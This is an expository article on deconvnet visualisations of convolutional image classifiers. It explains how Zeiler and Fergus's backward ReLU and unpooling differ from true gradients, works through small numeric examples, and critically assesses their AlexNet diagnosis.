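# Deconvolutional network visualisation and its treatment of rectified units, compared with true gradients

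## Convolutional networks, rectified units and gradients

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, makes a picture of what one unit inside a trained image classifier responds to. It starts from the unit's value on a particular image and works backwards through the layers to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied it to classifiers of ordinary photographs. The procedure closely resembles the standard computation of a gradient and differs mainly in how it treats rectified units.

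### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, the values run from 0 to 255. Practitioners commonly subtract the average of the training images first, so that the inputs lie on both sides of zero.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter (or kernel), across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the image responds to the same edge anywhere else. A filter spans all the channels of its input, so a "3 × 3" filter on a three-channel colour image has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, as Birchfield points out in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

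The grid of results from one filter is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. A hidden unit is a single entry in a feature map, the result of one filter at one position. "Hidden" means only that the unit is between the input and the final output.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows the convolution and outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Positive values go through unchanged and negative values become zero. A unit is active for an image if z > 0. The function became popular because networks learn faster with it than with the older S-shaped functions, which flatten at both ends. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a test in which a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same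 network with the tanh function.

Many layers end with max pooling. A small window moves over each feature map and keeps only the largest value inside it, which shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to the exact position of a feature. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, write the whole layer in one line:

A′ = maxpool(ReLU(A * K + b))

Here A is the layer's input, K its filters, b the biases and * the convolution. Some networks of the period also normalise the values across neighbouring feature maps.

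A hidden unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. Receptive fields grow with depth because each unit takes input from a neighbourhood of units in the previous layer, whose receptive fields together cover a larger area. The layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues give for their network imply receptive fields of 11 × 11 pixels in the first convolutional layer, 51 × 51 in the second and 163 × 163 in the fifth, for a 224 × 224 image.

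The last few layers are usually fully connected, which means that every unit takes input from every unit of the layer below. The final one produces a number S_c for each class c, the class score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The softmax computes each class's probability from the scores of all the classes, so the probability of one class can rise because the score of another falls. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the scores before the softmax in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

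Four names from this field recur in the experiments with deconvnets:

- ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs. Its annual challenge used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 classes.
- Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable guesses. The challenge adopted it because each photograph carries one label even when it shows several objects, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains.
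- AlexNet is the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. A single copy had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the 2012 challenge. The winning entry averaged seven networks and got 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.
- VGG-16 is a deeper network by Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, which uses only 3 × 3 filters. *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Microorganism Image Analysis* (2021) counts 13 convolutional, five max-pooling and three fully connected layers in it.

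### Why only the first layer can be viewed directly

The 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer each measure 11 × 11 × 3. The three slices correspond to red, green and blue, so shifting and rescaling the weights turns each filter into a small colour picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96, and most show either stripes of a particular width and direction or blobs of colour.

Such a picture is informative because the filter's response is a sum of products between weights and pixels. Among all patches of the same overall strength (the sum of squared pixel values), the response is largest for the patch proportional to the filter, so a picture of the filter also shows the pattern that excites it most.

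Second-layer filters can't be displayed or interpreted in the same way. AlexNet's measure 5 × 5 × 48, and the 48 slices correspond to feature maps, which have no colour, so printing them would give 48 tiny grey squares per filter. Their weights multiply values that have already gone through a ReLU and a pooling window, so what a given weight means in terms of pixels depends on which first-layer units are active and which position held the maximum in each window. Because these vary from image to image, no single fixed pattern can represent the unit.

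Zeiler and Fergus wrote that people routinely visualised features, but mostly in the first layer, where projection to pixels was possible. They used the deconvnet to project features from deeper layers to pixels, one unit and one image at a time.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

The gradient is another way to relate a deep unit to the pixels. Let f be the value of the chosen unit or class score, and let x_i be the numbers that make up the image. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_i, one for each pixel and colour channel.

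Simonyan and colleagues introduce it by way of a classifier with no hidden layers, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = wᵀI + b. The weights w then show directly how much each pixel counts. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

If the network consists only of convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the approximation is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the maximum in each pooling window stays at the same position. The same definition applies to a hidden unit, with its activation in place of S. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes the computation for a single neuron as a simple backward pass after a forward pass.

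That backward pass is backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network. In training, it computes derivatives with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the computation continues down to the pixels. The algorithm first runs the network forwards on the image and stores the intermediate values. It then starts at f, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works down one layer at a time. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to convert the derivatives of f with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs. The derivatives passed down from layer to layer are called the backward signal.

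**ReLU.** Take one unit with input z and output a = max(0, z). The chain rule gives

∂f/∂z = ∂f/∂a · da/dz

and the second factor is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for z > 0 and 0 for z < 0. (At exactly zero the function has a corner and no derivative, and the usual convention is to take 0.) So:

- if z > 0, then ∂f/∂z = ∂f/∂a, and the signal goes through unchanged, whatever its sign;
- if z ≤ 0, then ∂f/∂z = 0, and the signal stops there.

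The forward mask records which units had a positive input z to their ReLU in the forward pass. Backpropagation computes the true gradient by multiplying the backward signal by this mask at every ReLU.

**Convolution.** Suppose a filter with two weights, p and q, runs over three inputs and gives y₁ = p·x₁ + q·x₂ and y₂ = p·x₂ + q·x₃. If g₁ and g₂ are the derivatives of f with respect to y₁ and y₂, then the derivatives with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are p·g₁, q·g₁ + p·g₂ and q·g₂. The backward pass multiplies each output's derivative by the filter weights, sends the results to the corresponding inputs, and adds those that reach the same input. This operation is a transposed convolution, though many papers call it "deconvolution". *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) advises against that name because in mathematics a deconvolution undoes a convolution, and a transposed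 convolution does not. The bias affects the backward pass only by helping to determine which units were active.

Max pooling outputs only the largest value in each window, so a tiny change to any other value leaves the output unchanged. The whole signal therefore goes back to the position of the maximum, and the other positions get zero.

This example combines the steps in a network small enough to work out by hand. The network has two pixels, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and three hidden units with inputs z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = x₂ − x₁. The score is f = 3a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃.

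| Hidden unit | Input z | Output a | Signal arriving, ∂f/∂a | Signal after the ReLU, ∂f/∂z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The score is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. In the backward pass, unit 2 passes on its negative signal because it was active, and unit 3 blocks a positive signal because it was inactive. The first pixel feeds units 1 and 3 with weights 1 and −1, so its derivative is 3 · 1 + 0 · (−1) = 3. The second pixel, x₂, feeds all three units with weights −1, 1 and 1, so its derivative is 3 · (−1) + (−1) · 1 + 0 · 1 = −4. If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.01, the score falls from 2 to 1.96, which matches the expected change of −4 · 0.01 = −0.04.

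The gradient measures how much f would change, and in which direction, if each pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. That is a reasonable guess about trained classifiers, but it does not follow from the definition of the gradient, which does not involve objects.

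The gradient also does not give the effect of a large change, such as painting over part of the image. In the small network, raising x₂ from 1 to 2.5 would lower the score by 6 if the slope stayed at −4. The score actually falls by 3.5, because unit 1 switches off and unit 3 switches on along the way. An inactive hidden unit is a more extreme case, since its gradient is zero at every pixel, however close it is to switching on. This is one reason to start a visualisation from a unit that responds strongly to the chosen image.

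### From a backward image to a picture

A backward pass produces one signed number for each pixel and colour channel. Because these numbers are not brightness values, displaying them as an image requires choosing how to convert them.

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and then kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 gets the value 0.9. The result is a grey map of how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but it does not show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. For their published maps, they also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. The other common choice keeps the signs and colours, showing zero as mid-grey, positive values as lighter and negative values as darker. A backward image displayed this way can look like a faint drawing or relief of the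 photograph.

The choice between displaying absolute values and signed values can change a pixel from white to black. In the two-pixel example, the derivatives are 3 and −4. If the image shows absolute values, rescaled so that the largest becomes 255, the second pixel is white and the first is light grey (191). If zero is shown as mid-grey, the first pixel is light and the second is black.

Rescaling also affects how maps look. If each map is stretched to fill the available range, two maps look equally strong even when one has values a thousand times larger than the other. A few extreme values can push everything else towards black, or towards grey in the signed version, and authors may therefore want to clip them or raise the contrast. Zeiler and Fergus state in one figure caption that they artificially enhanced the colour contrast. None of this is improper, but a difference between two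 published pictures can come from the display rather than the backward pass. Ras and colleagues add that people read the same heat map differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

### Activation maximisation

Before the deconvnet, the main way to visualise a deeper unit was activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. It searches for an image that excites the unit as much as possible. With the network's weights fixed, it repeatedly computes the gradient of the unit with respect to the pixels and moves the image a small step in that direction. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to class scores, looking for the image I that maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values. They began from an all-zero image and added the average training image at the end. Maximising the softmax probability instead produced less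 clear images. The result is a synthetic image that represents a class or unit in general, and Ras and colleagues note that the method is not well suited to explaining an individual prediction. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the search needs a carefully chosen starting point and that one optimal image gives no information about the unit's invariances, meaning the range of different patterns to which it responds equally well. They preferred to start from real photographs that already excited the unit strongly and to look for what in each photograph had excited it.

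## From a learning method to a probe of trained networks (2010 to 2013)

The deconvnet began as a way to learn features from unlabelled images. Zeiler, Fergus and their colleagues at New York University developed it in papers from 2010 and 2011. In 2013 they attached the same structure to trained classifiers and used it only for visualisation.

### Rebuilding an image from sparse feature maps

A convolutional network computes its feature maps from the image. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010), reversed the direction: their model computes the image from the feature maps. Each colour channel y_c of the image is a sum of feature maps z_k, each convolved with a learned filter f_k,c:

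y_c ≈ Σ_k z_k * f_k,c

A feature map in this model specifies where to place copies of a filter and how strongly to weight each one. If a filter looks like a short vertical edge, a value of 0.8 at some position in its map adds that edge to the image at that position, scaled by 0.8.

Many different sets of maps can produce the same image. The 2010 experiments used 100 × 100 images, 7 × 7 filters and nine first-layer maps of 106 × 106 entries, which makes about 101,000 unknown values for 10,000 pixels. To choose among the solutions, the model prefers maps that consist mostly of zeros. For one image, it minimises

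C(y) = (λ/2) Σ_c ‖Σ_k z_k * f_k,c − y_c‖² + Σ_k |z_k|

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt image, and the second is the sum of the absolute values in all the maps. λ sets their relative weight. If one entry already accounts for an edge, a second entry for the same edge barely reduces the error but adds to the penalty, so the minimum tends to have few active entries.

Training alternates between finding the best maps for each image with the filters fixed, and adjusting the filters, which all images share, with the maps fixed. Finding the maps means undoing a convolution, much as software does when it sharpens a blurred photograph, so the name "deconvolutional" was accurate in 2010. This step was slow because no formula gives the maps directly from the image, so every new image needs its own optimisation. Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in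 Computer Vision* (2014), gives times of 2.5, 10 and 55 seconds for the first, second and third layers on a 150 × 150 image.

Each higher layer treats the feature maps of the layer below as its input image. When the network was trained on photographs of fruit and vegetables or of city streets, the first layer learned edges, the second learned corners, junctions and curves, and the third learned boxes and groups of parallel lines. Zeiler and colleagues displayed the higher filters by projecting them down to pixels. Since this first model had no pooling and no ReLUs, the projection used only convolutions, and each filter produced the same picture for every input image.

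### Where the switches came from

*Deconvolutional Networks* had two weaknesses that its successor was meant to fix. First, large structures vary much more in shape than edges do, and storing every possible corner separately would require an enormous number of filters. Second, each layer learned to rebuild only the layer beneath it, so the connection to the pixels weakened with each higher layer.

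Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling between the layers and recorded the position of each maximum in a switch. The switches differ from image to image, so one filter in an upper layer can produce slightly different shapes, with its parts shifted to fit the image. They also allow every layer to rebuild the pixels themselves. The reconstruction from layer l is

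ŷ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ … F_l z_l

where F is convolution with a layer's filters and U is unpooling with the recorded switches. Read from right to left, the formula describes a path from layer l down to the image. Once the switches are fixed, every step on this path is linear, which makes the gradients needed for training easy to compute. Unpooling is then the exact transpose of pooling.

This path has no ReLU. The feature maps could hold negative values, and pooling selected the value with the largest magnitude, so it would choose −0.86 over 0.71 and keep the negative sign. Zeiler and colleagues also applied no sparsity penalty to the intermediate reconstructions. Negative values therefore reached the pixels along with positive ones.

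The 2011 model already produced pictures from single activations. For each image, the team took the few largest activations in the fourth layer and projected each one separately to the pixels. With a photograph of a woman, one activation rebuilt mainly her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and another rebuilt her hair. Activations of the same fourth-layer map gave quite different pictures for different images because the switches in the layers below differed.

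### The move to trained classifiers

Zeiler explains in his thesis why the group stopped trying to learn features this way. It was hard to match the best classifiers using features learned without labels. Adding a classification term to the reconstruction and sparsity terms meant balancing three weights, and training became unstable. For each image, the method also needed several rounds of optimisation and had to store maps and pooling positions, which was impractical for millions of photographs. AlexNet's success on ImageNet was another reason to change.

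The two kinds of network were similar enough to make this easy. Zeiler describes the forward pass of a convolutional network as the backward pass of a deconvolutional one, and vice versa. Both use the same convolutions and their transposes, in opposite directions.

A first use of the idea appeared in January 2013, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained classifiers in which each pooling window passes on a randomly chosen value, with larger values more likely to be chosen. To see the effect, they projected all the third-layer maps for a photograph of a horse back to pixels. Their description of the projection includes unpooling and transposed filters, but no ReLU.

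The experiment also tested how much the recorded positions matter. With ordinary max pooling, the picture had many of the photograph's edges, but with average pooling, which has no maximum to record, it had no discernible structure. Positions drawn at random, with probability proportional to the activations, gave pictures close to the max-pooling one, with small local distortions. When Zeiler and Fergus drew the positions uniformly instead, almost all of the structure disappeared, especially when they did so in the lower layers. Much of a projection's resemblance to the photograph therefore comes from the pooling positions, which are a record of the whole image and are the same whichever unit the projection starts from.

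*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which followed in November 2013, used the deconvnet "just as a probe of an already trained convnet". This deconvnet uses the classifier's filters, transposed, so it has no weights of its own, and it has no objective to minimise. The 2010 and 2011 models could also generate new images by sampling, whereas Zeiler and Fergus point out that their projections are not samples, because the classifier has no generative process.

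### The 2013 algorithm

To make a projection for one unit in layer L:

1. Run the image forwards through the classifier. Keep the feature maps and, at each max-pooling layer, the switches.
2. Choose one activation in layer L and set every other value in that layer to zero, including those in the other feature maps.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere.
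4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed convolution, which gives a signal for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels. Skip step 3 wherever the classifier has no pooling.

If R_l is the signal at the output of layer l, steps 3 to 5 amount to

R_(l−1) = F_lᵀ max(0, U_l R_l)

with F_lᵀ for the transposed convolution. R_L holds the single chosen activation and R_0 is the projection.

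Each layer's rectification comes before its filtering, and the chosen activation is already positive, so the first rectification does nothing. A projection from the first layer is therefore just the unit's filter, scaled and placed at the right spot, and the backward ReLU can change the result only when the projection starts at the second layer or higher. Because filtering comes last, the pixels can receive negative values. Doubling the starting activation doubles every value down to the pixels, which changes only the strength of the picture, and rescaling for display removes that difference.

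Each projection shows the contribution of one activation. In the version they published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus call this a general shortcoming, because a layer normally represents an image through many activations at once.

### Unpooling in numbers

Suppose that a 2 × 2 pooling window contains these values on the way up:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0.4 |

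Max pooling outputs 0.9 and the switch records "top right". On the way down, suppose that a signal of 0.5 arrives from the layer above. Unpooling gives:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Unpooling doesn't restore the original 0.9, because the switch stores only its position, and the value placed there comes from the layer above. The 0.2 and the 0.4 are lost altogether, which is why Zeiler and Fergus call unpooling an approximate inverse.

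Their classifier used 3 × 3 pooling windows that moved two positions at a time, so neighbouring windows overlapped and one unit could be the maximum of several windows. They do not specify what happens when two signals return to the same position. Adding the signals would make unpooling the transpose of pooling, as in the 2011 model, and match backpropagation.

### Transposed convolution and the flipped filter

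A filter with weights (1, 2, 3) fits at two positions on an input of four values, so the forward convolution has two outputs. If the signal on the way down has the values 2 and 1 at those positions, the transposed convolution adds up copies of the filter weighted by these values, as Batra describes in lecture slides.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × filter, at the first position | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
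| 1 × filter, at the second position | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Zeiler and Fergus write that in practice this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. The flip is needed when a program computes the same result by sliding a filter instead of adding copies. Padding the signal with zeros gives (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0), and sliding the reversed filter (3, 2, 1) across it gives 2, 5, 8 and 3 again. The third result, for example, is 3 · 2 + 2 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 8.

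The order reverses because the calculation now starts from an input. The input x₃ reaches the first output through the filter's last weight and the second output through its middle weight, so reading the outputs from left to right means reading the weights from right to left. In two dimensions, the order reverses along both axes. The picture stays upright despite the flip, because the copies in the table have the filter's original orientation.

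Running (2, 5, 8, 3) forwards through the filter gives 36 and 30, which are far from 2 and 1. The November 2013 text says that the transposed filters "invert" the convolution. The 2014 version changes this to "approximately invert" and compares them with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. The comparison is only partly helpful, because training forces an autoencoder's transposed filters to give a good reconstruction, while a classifier's training does not.

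### Checkerboard patterns

Many convolutional layers move their filter by a step, called the stride, of more than one position. In the transposed convolution, the stride becomes the distance between neighbouring copies of the filter. If the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride, some positions receive more copies than others.

With a filter (1, 1, 1), a stride of 2 and a signal of four 1s, the copies add up to

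1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

The signal is constant, but the result alternates between 1 and 2. In an image, the unevenness along the two axes multiplies, so some pixels receive four times as much as others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, identified this as a cause of the fine grids that often appear in images generated by neural networks. They found the grids even in untrained networks with random weights.

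Some networks for image segmentation (labelling every pixel) contain "deconvolution" layers that learn their own weights to enlarge feature maps. These layers share only the transposed convolution with the deconvnet.

A deconvnet runs the classifier's strided layers backwards, so its projections can contain the same patterns. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and move with a stride of 4, so two or three copies of a filter overlap at each pixel along one axis, and four to nine overlap across both axes. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier has 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2, so nine to 16 copies overlap across both axes. In practice the pattern is less regular than the overlap alone would make it, because unpooling leaves most of the signal at zero and the filter weights vary.

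A grid in a projection is therefore not evidence that the unit responds to grids. The problem isn't specific to the deconvnet, because computing a gradient through a strided convolution uses the same operation. Odena and colleagues also found checkerboards in gradients, along with a less organised fine pattern that they believed max pooling caused.

### What the backward ReLU does to a projection

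The following network is small enough to trace a signal through every layer down to the input. The input has five pixels with values 1, 3, 0, 2 and 1. The first layer has two filters, A = (1, −1), which responds where brightness falls from left to right, and B = (−1, 1), which responds where it rises. Their outputs pass through a ReLU and then max pooling in windows of two. One second-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pooled values, with weights 1 and −1 for the two from A and 1 and 0 for the two from B.

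| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| After the convolution | −2, 3, −2, 1 | 2, −3, 2, −1 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| After pooling | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Switches | positions 2 and 4 | positions 1 and 3 |

The second-layer unit has the value 3 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. The deconvnet starts from this 4 and multiplies it by the unit's weights:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the unit | 4, −4 | 4, 0 |
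| After unpooling | 0, 4, 0, −4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| After the backward ReLU | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

The last step places 4 · (1, −1) at the second position and 4 · (−1, 1) at the first. Their sum is the projection:

−4, 8, −4, 0, 0

It shows a bright pixel between two darker ones, which resembles the start of the input (1, 3, 0). The last two pixels are blank, although they affected the unit. The fall in brightness from 2 to 1 reduced the unit's value by 1, but the backward ReLU removed the −4 that carried this information.

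### The reasons for rectifying

In the 2013 text, Zeiler and Fergus give one reason for the backward ReLU, an argument from consistency. The classifier's ReLUs keep its feature maps non-negative, so a valid reconstruction of those maps should be non-negative too. They did not derive the backward ReLU from an objective, although they had derived the steps of the 2011 model that way, and they cite no experiment to support it.

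The argument depends on what the backward signal represents. If it is an estimate of the feature maps, which cannot be negative, then zero is the nearest permitted value to any negative one. If it is a derivative, a negative value means that a stronger response in that lower unit would weaken the chosen one. Even an estimate can still be wrong after the backward ReLU, which keeps a positive signal at a unit whose output on this image was zero, where a correct reconstruction would also be zero.

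Zeiler had some earlier evidence for positive feature maps. In his thesis, he reports that requiring them in an unsupervised deconvolutional network cut its error on handwritten digits from 2.04% to 1.25% with max pooling, and from 2.32% to 0.84% with a smoother kind of pooling. This is a good reason to learn non-negative features, but it doesn't show that a backward pass through a trained classifier should discard negative signals.

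The 2014 version adds three remarks relevant to the comparison with gradients. First, the downward path leaves out contrast normalisation. The classifier's first two layers divide each value by a quantity that grows with the values at the same position in other feature maps. A true derivative would rescale the signal accordingly and pass some of it to those other maps, often with the opposite sign. The deconvnet passes the signal through unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus give no reason for the omission, which looks like a simplification.

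Zeiler and Fergus also remark that the procedure is similar to backpropagating a single strong activation, that is, computing ∂h/∂X for an activation h and an image X, except that the deconvnet applies its ReLU independently of the forward pass and skips contrast normalisation. The remark describes the method but does not justify it, and they offer no proof. Simonyan and colleagues had by then worked out the correspondence between the deconvnet and backpropagation layer by layer, in December 2013.

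The third remark, a footnote, contains the only experimental reason for the backward ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus had also tried rectifying with the forward mask, "but the resulting visualizations were significantly less clear". If the forward mask replaces the backward ReLU, the procedure computes the true gradient, apart from the overall scale and the missing contrast normalisation. The footnote is therefore in effect an early report that deconvnet projections looked clearer than gradient maps.

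It is a judgement about appearance. The footnote includes no example pictures, no number of units tried and no definition of clarity. In the five-pixel network, the forward mask would let the −4 through, because the unit at that position was active, and the projection would become

−4, 8, −4, −4, 4

This is exactly four times the gradient. It is busier than the deconvnet's version and arguably harder to read as a picture of one feature, but it includes the two pixels that lowered the unit's value.

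## What the first deconvnet pictures showed (2013 to 2014)

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer classifier similar to AlexNet on ImageNet and used the deconvnet to find out what its feature maps respond to. They also used it to look for faults in AlexNet's design and tested whether the projections point to the right part of the image.

### Nine projections per feature map

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs kept out of training, for the nine strongest activations. They projected each one separately and printed the nine projections in a grid, next to the photograph patches that produced them. Their main figure shows these grids for randomly selected maps in layers 2 to 5.

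Nine projections let a reader see what stays the same and what varies among the patterns that excite a map, while a single projection would show only one of them. If a map's nine projections show dogs' faces in different poses, for example, the exact pose probably has little effect on its activation. Other groups were already publishing crops of photographs that strongly excited a unit, and the projections were an attempt to show which structures inside each crop had excited it.

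A layer 5 map has 13 × 13 positions, so the validation set produces about 8.5 million activations per map, and the nine in the grid are roughly the top one in a million. Weaker activations of the same map might come from different patterns.

### From corners to whole objects

The projections became more complex from layer to layer. The last column of this table comes from a separate experiment, in which Zeiler and Fergus trained a linear classifier on each layer's features to classify photographs from Caltech-101, a smaller collection of labelled object images.

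| Layer | What they saw in the projections | Accuracy on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours | 66.2% |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, and text | 72.3% |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs | 76.6% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 86.2% |

First-layer features gave 44.8% accuracy. The rise in accuracy supports the general idea of a hierarchy without relying on the deconvnet, but it doesn't confirm the description of any particular feature map.

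Another experiment supports the claim that higher layers are less sensitive to how an object is placed. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs by varying amounts. Small changes altered the first layer's features drastically but layer 7's much less. The class probabilities were stable under shifts and scaling, but generally not under rotation.

The most striking grid belongs to a map in layer 5. Its nine photographs seem to have little in common, but the projections show the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the crops would probably look for a shared object in the foreground, so this is the best example of a projection adding something that the photographs alone do not show. That the map responds to grass is still a hypothesis. It would be easy to test by giving the network grass without the objects or the objects without grass, but Zeiler and Fergus report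 no such test.

In the dog-face projections, the eyes and noses are exaggerated compared with the photographs. A different experiment suggests that the network treats these parts consistently. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and recorded which features rose and which fell. They then scored how much this pattern differed between dogs, so a low score means a consistent effect. In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. In layer 7, the scores for the eyes and nose were almost the same as those for random parts.

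It is less clear how much a coherent grid reveals about a single unit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Fergus, collected the photographs that most excited single units in AlexNet, and then those that most excited random weighted combinations of units. The two kinds of set looked equally meaningful to them. They compared photographs rather than projections, but the nine photographs in a deconvnet grid come from the same kind of search, so their resemblance is weak evidence that the unit has a special role. However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a partly conflicting finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random combinations do.

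The descriptions in the table are also judgements by eye. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation of visualisation research, because the people interpreting the pictures are typically the ones who invented the method.

### Features during training

Zeiler and Fergus also followed a random selection of maps through training. At eight points between the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and the 64th, they found each map's strongest activation, this time among the training images, and projected it. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs. They concluded that a network should train until it has fully converged. They trained theirs for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

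Some maps changed appearance suddenly because a different photograph now activated them most strongly. Two projections from different epochs can therefore differ because the network has changed, because the photograph has changed, or both. Using the same photographs at every epoch would have separated these two causes.

During training, a few first-layer filters came to dominate the rest, another problem that was visible without a deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus therefore scaled down any convolutional filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1, a step they describe as crucial.

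### Diagnosing AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. Suppose an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter that moves 4 pixels at a time samples the stripes at positions 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of their cycle, then at 0 again. Its responses take five steps, or 20 pixels, to complete one cycle, so in this feature map the stripes are indistinguishable from stripes four times as wide. A stride of 4 aliases any pattern that repeats in less than 8 pixels. A stride of 2 lowers the limit to 4 pixels, so the 5-pixel stripes keep their true spacing.

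The remedy was to use smaller first-layer filters and a smaller stride. This table compares the new model with their own replication of AlexNet, using a single network of each kind:

| | AlexNet replication | New model |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 7 × 7, stride 2 |
| Second-layer stride | 1 | 2 |
| Connections between convolutional layers | Partly sparse | Dense |
| Top-1 validation error | 40.5% | 38.4% |
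| Top-5 validation error | 18.1% | 16.5% |

Top-5 error fell by 1.6 percentage points, or about 800 of the 50,000 validation images. Averaging six networks gave an error of 14.8% on the test set. Zeiler's Clarifai entry won the 2013 challenge with 11.7%.

Zeiler and Fergus present the improvement as a success for visualisation, but there are several reasons to be more cautious. Other researchers repeated their claim. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, credits the deconvnet with suggesting the smaller filters that led to the best ImageNet results of 2013.

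The new model also replaced AlexNet's sparse connections with dense ones. AlexNet was split across two graphics cards, and in some layers each filter took input only from the feature maps on its own card. Zeiler and Fergus write that they made layers 3, 4 and 5 dense, but *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the sparse layers as 2, 4 and 5, with layer 3 already taking input from every map. In layers 4 and 5, dense connections double the number of weights per filter, from 3 × 3 × 192 to 3 × 3 × 384. Zeiler and Fergus report no network with only the first-layer changes, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the 1.6 points came from the diagnosis. Extra capacity in these layers did help in another of their experiments, where adding maps to layers 3 to 5 lowered the error from 16.5% to 16.0%.

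The second-layer stride also doubled, which cancels the finer sampling of the first layer, so the second convolution produces 26 × 26 maps in the new model and 27 × 27 maps in AlexNet. The redesign therefore mostly delayed the loss of resolution by one layer. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) used the same second-layer stride in a network modelled on this one, to keep computation time reasonable.

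Their study also included an AlexNet-like network with dense connections. This removes one of the confounding differences but adds another, because the network modelled on Zeiler and Fergus's had twice as many filters in layers 3 to 5. *OverFeat* (2013) also reduced the first-layer stride from 4 to 2, on the grounds that a larger stride is faster but hurts accuracy. The smaller stride probably did help, but it is uncertain how much.

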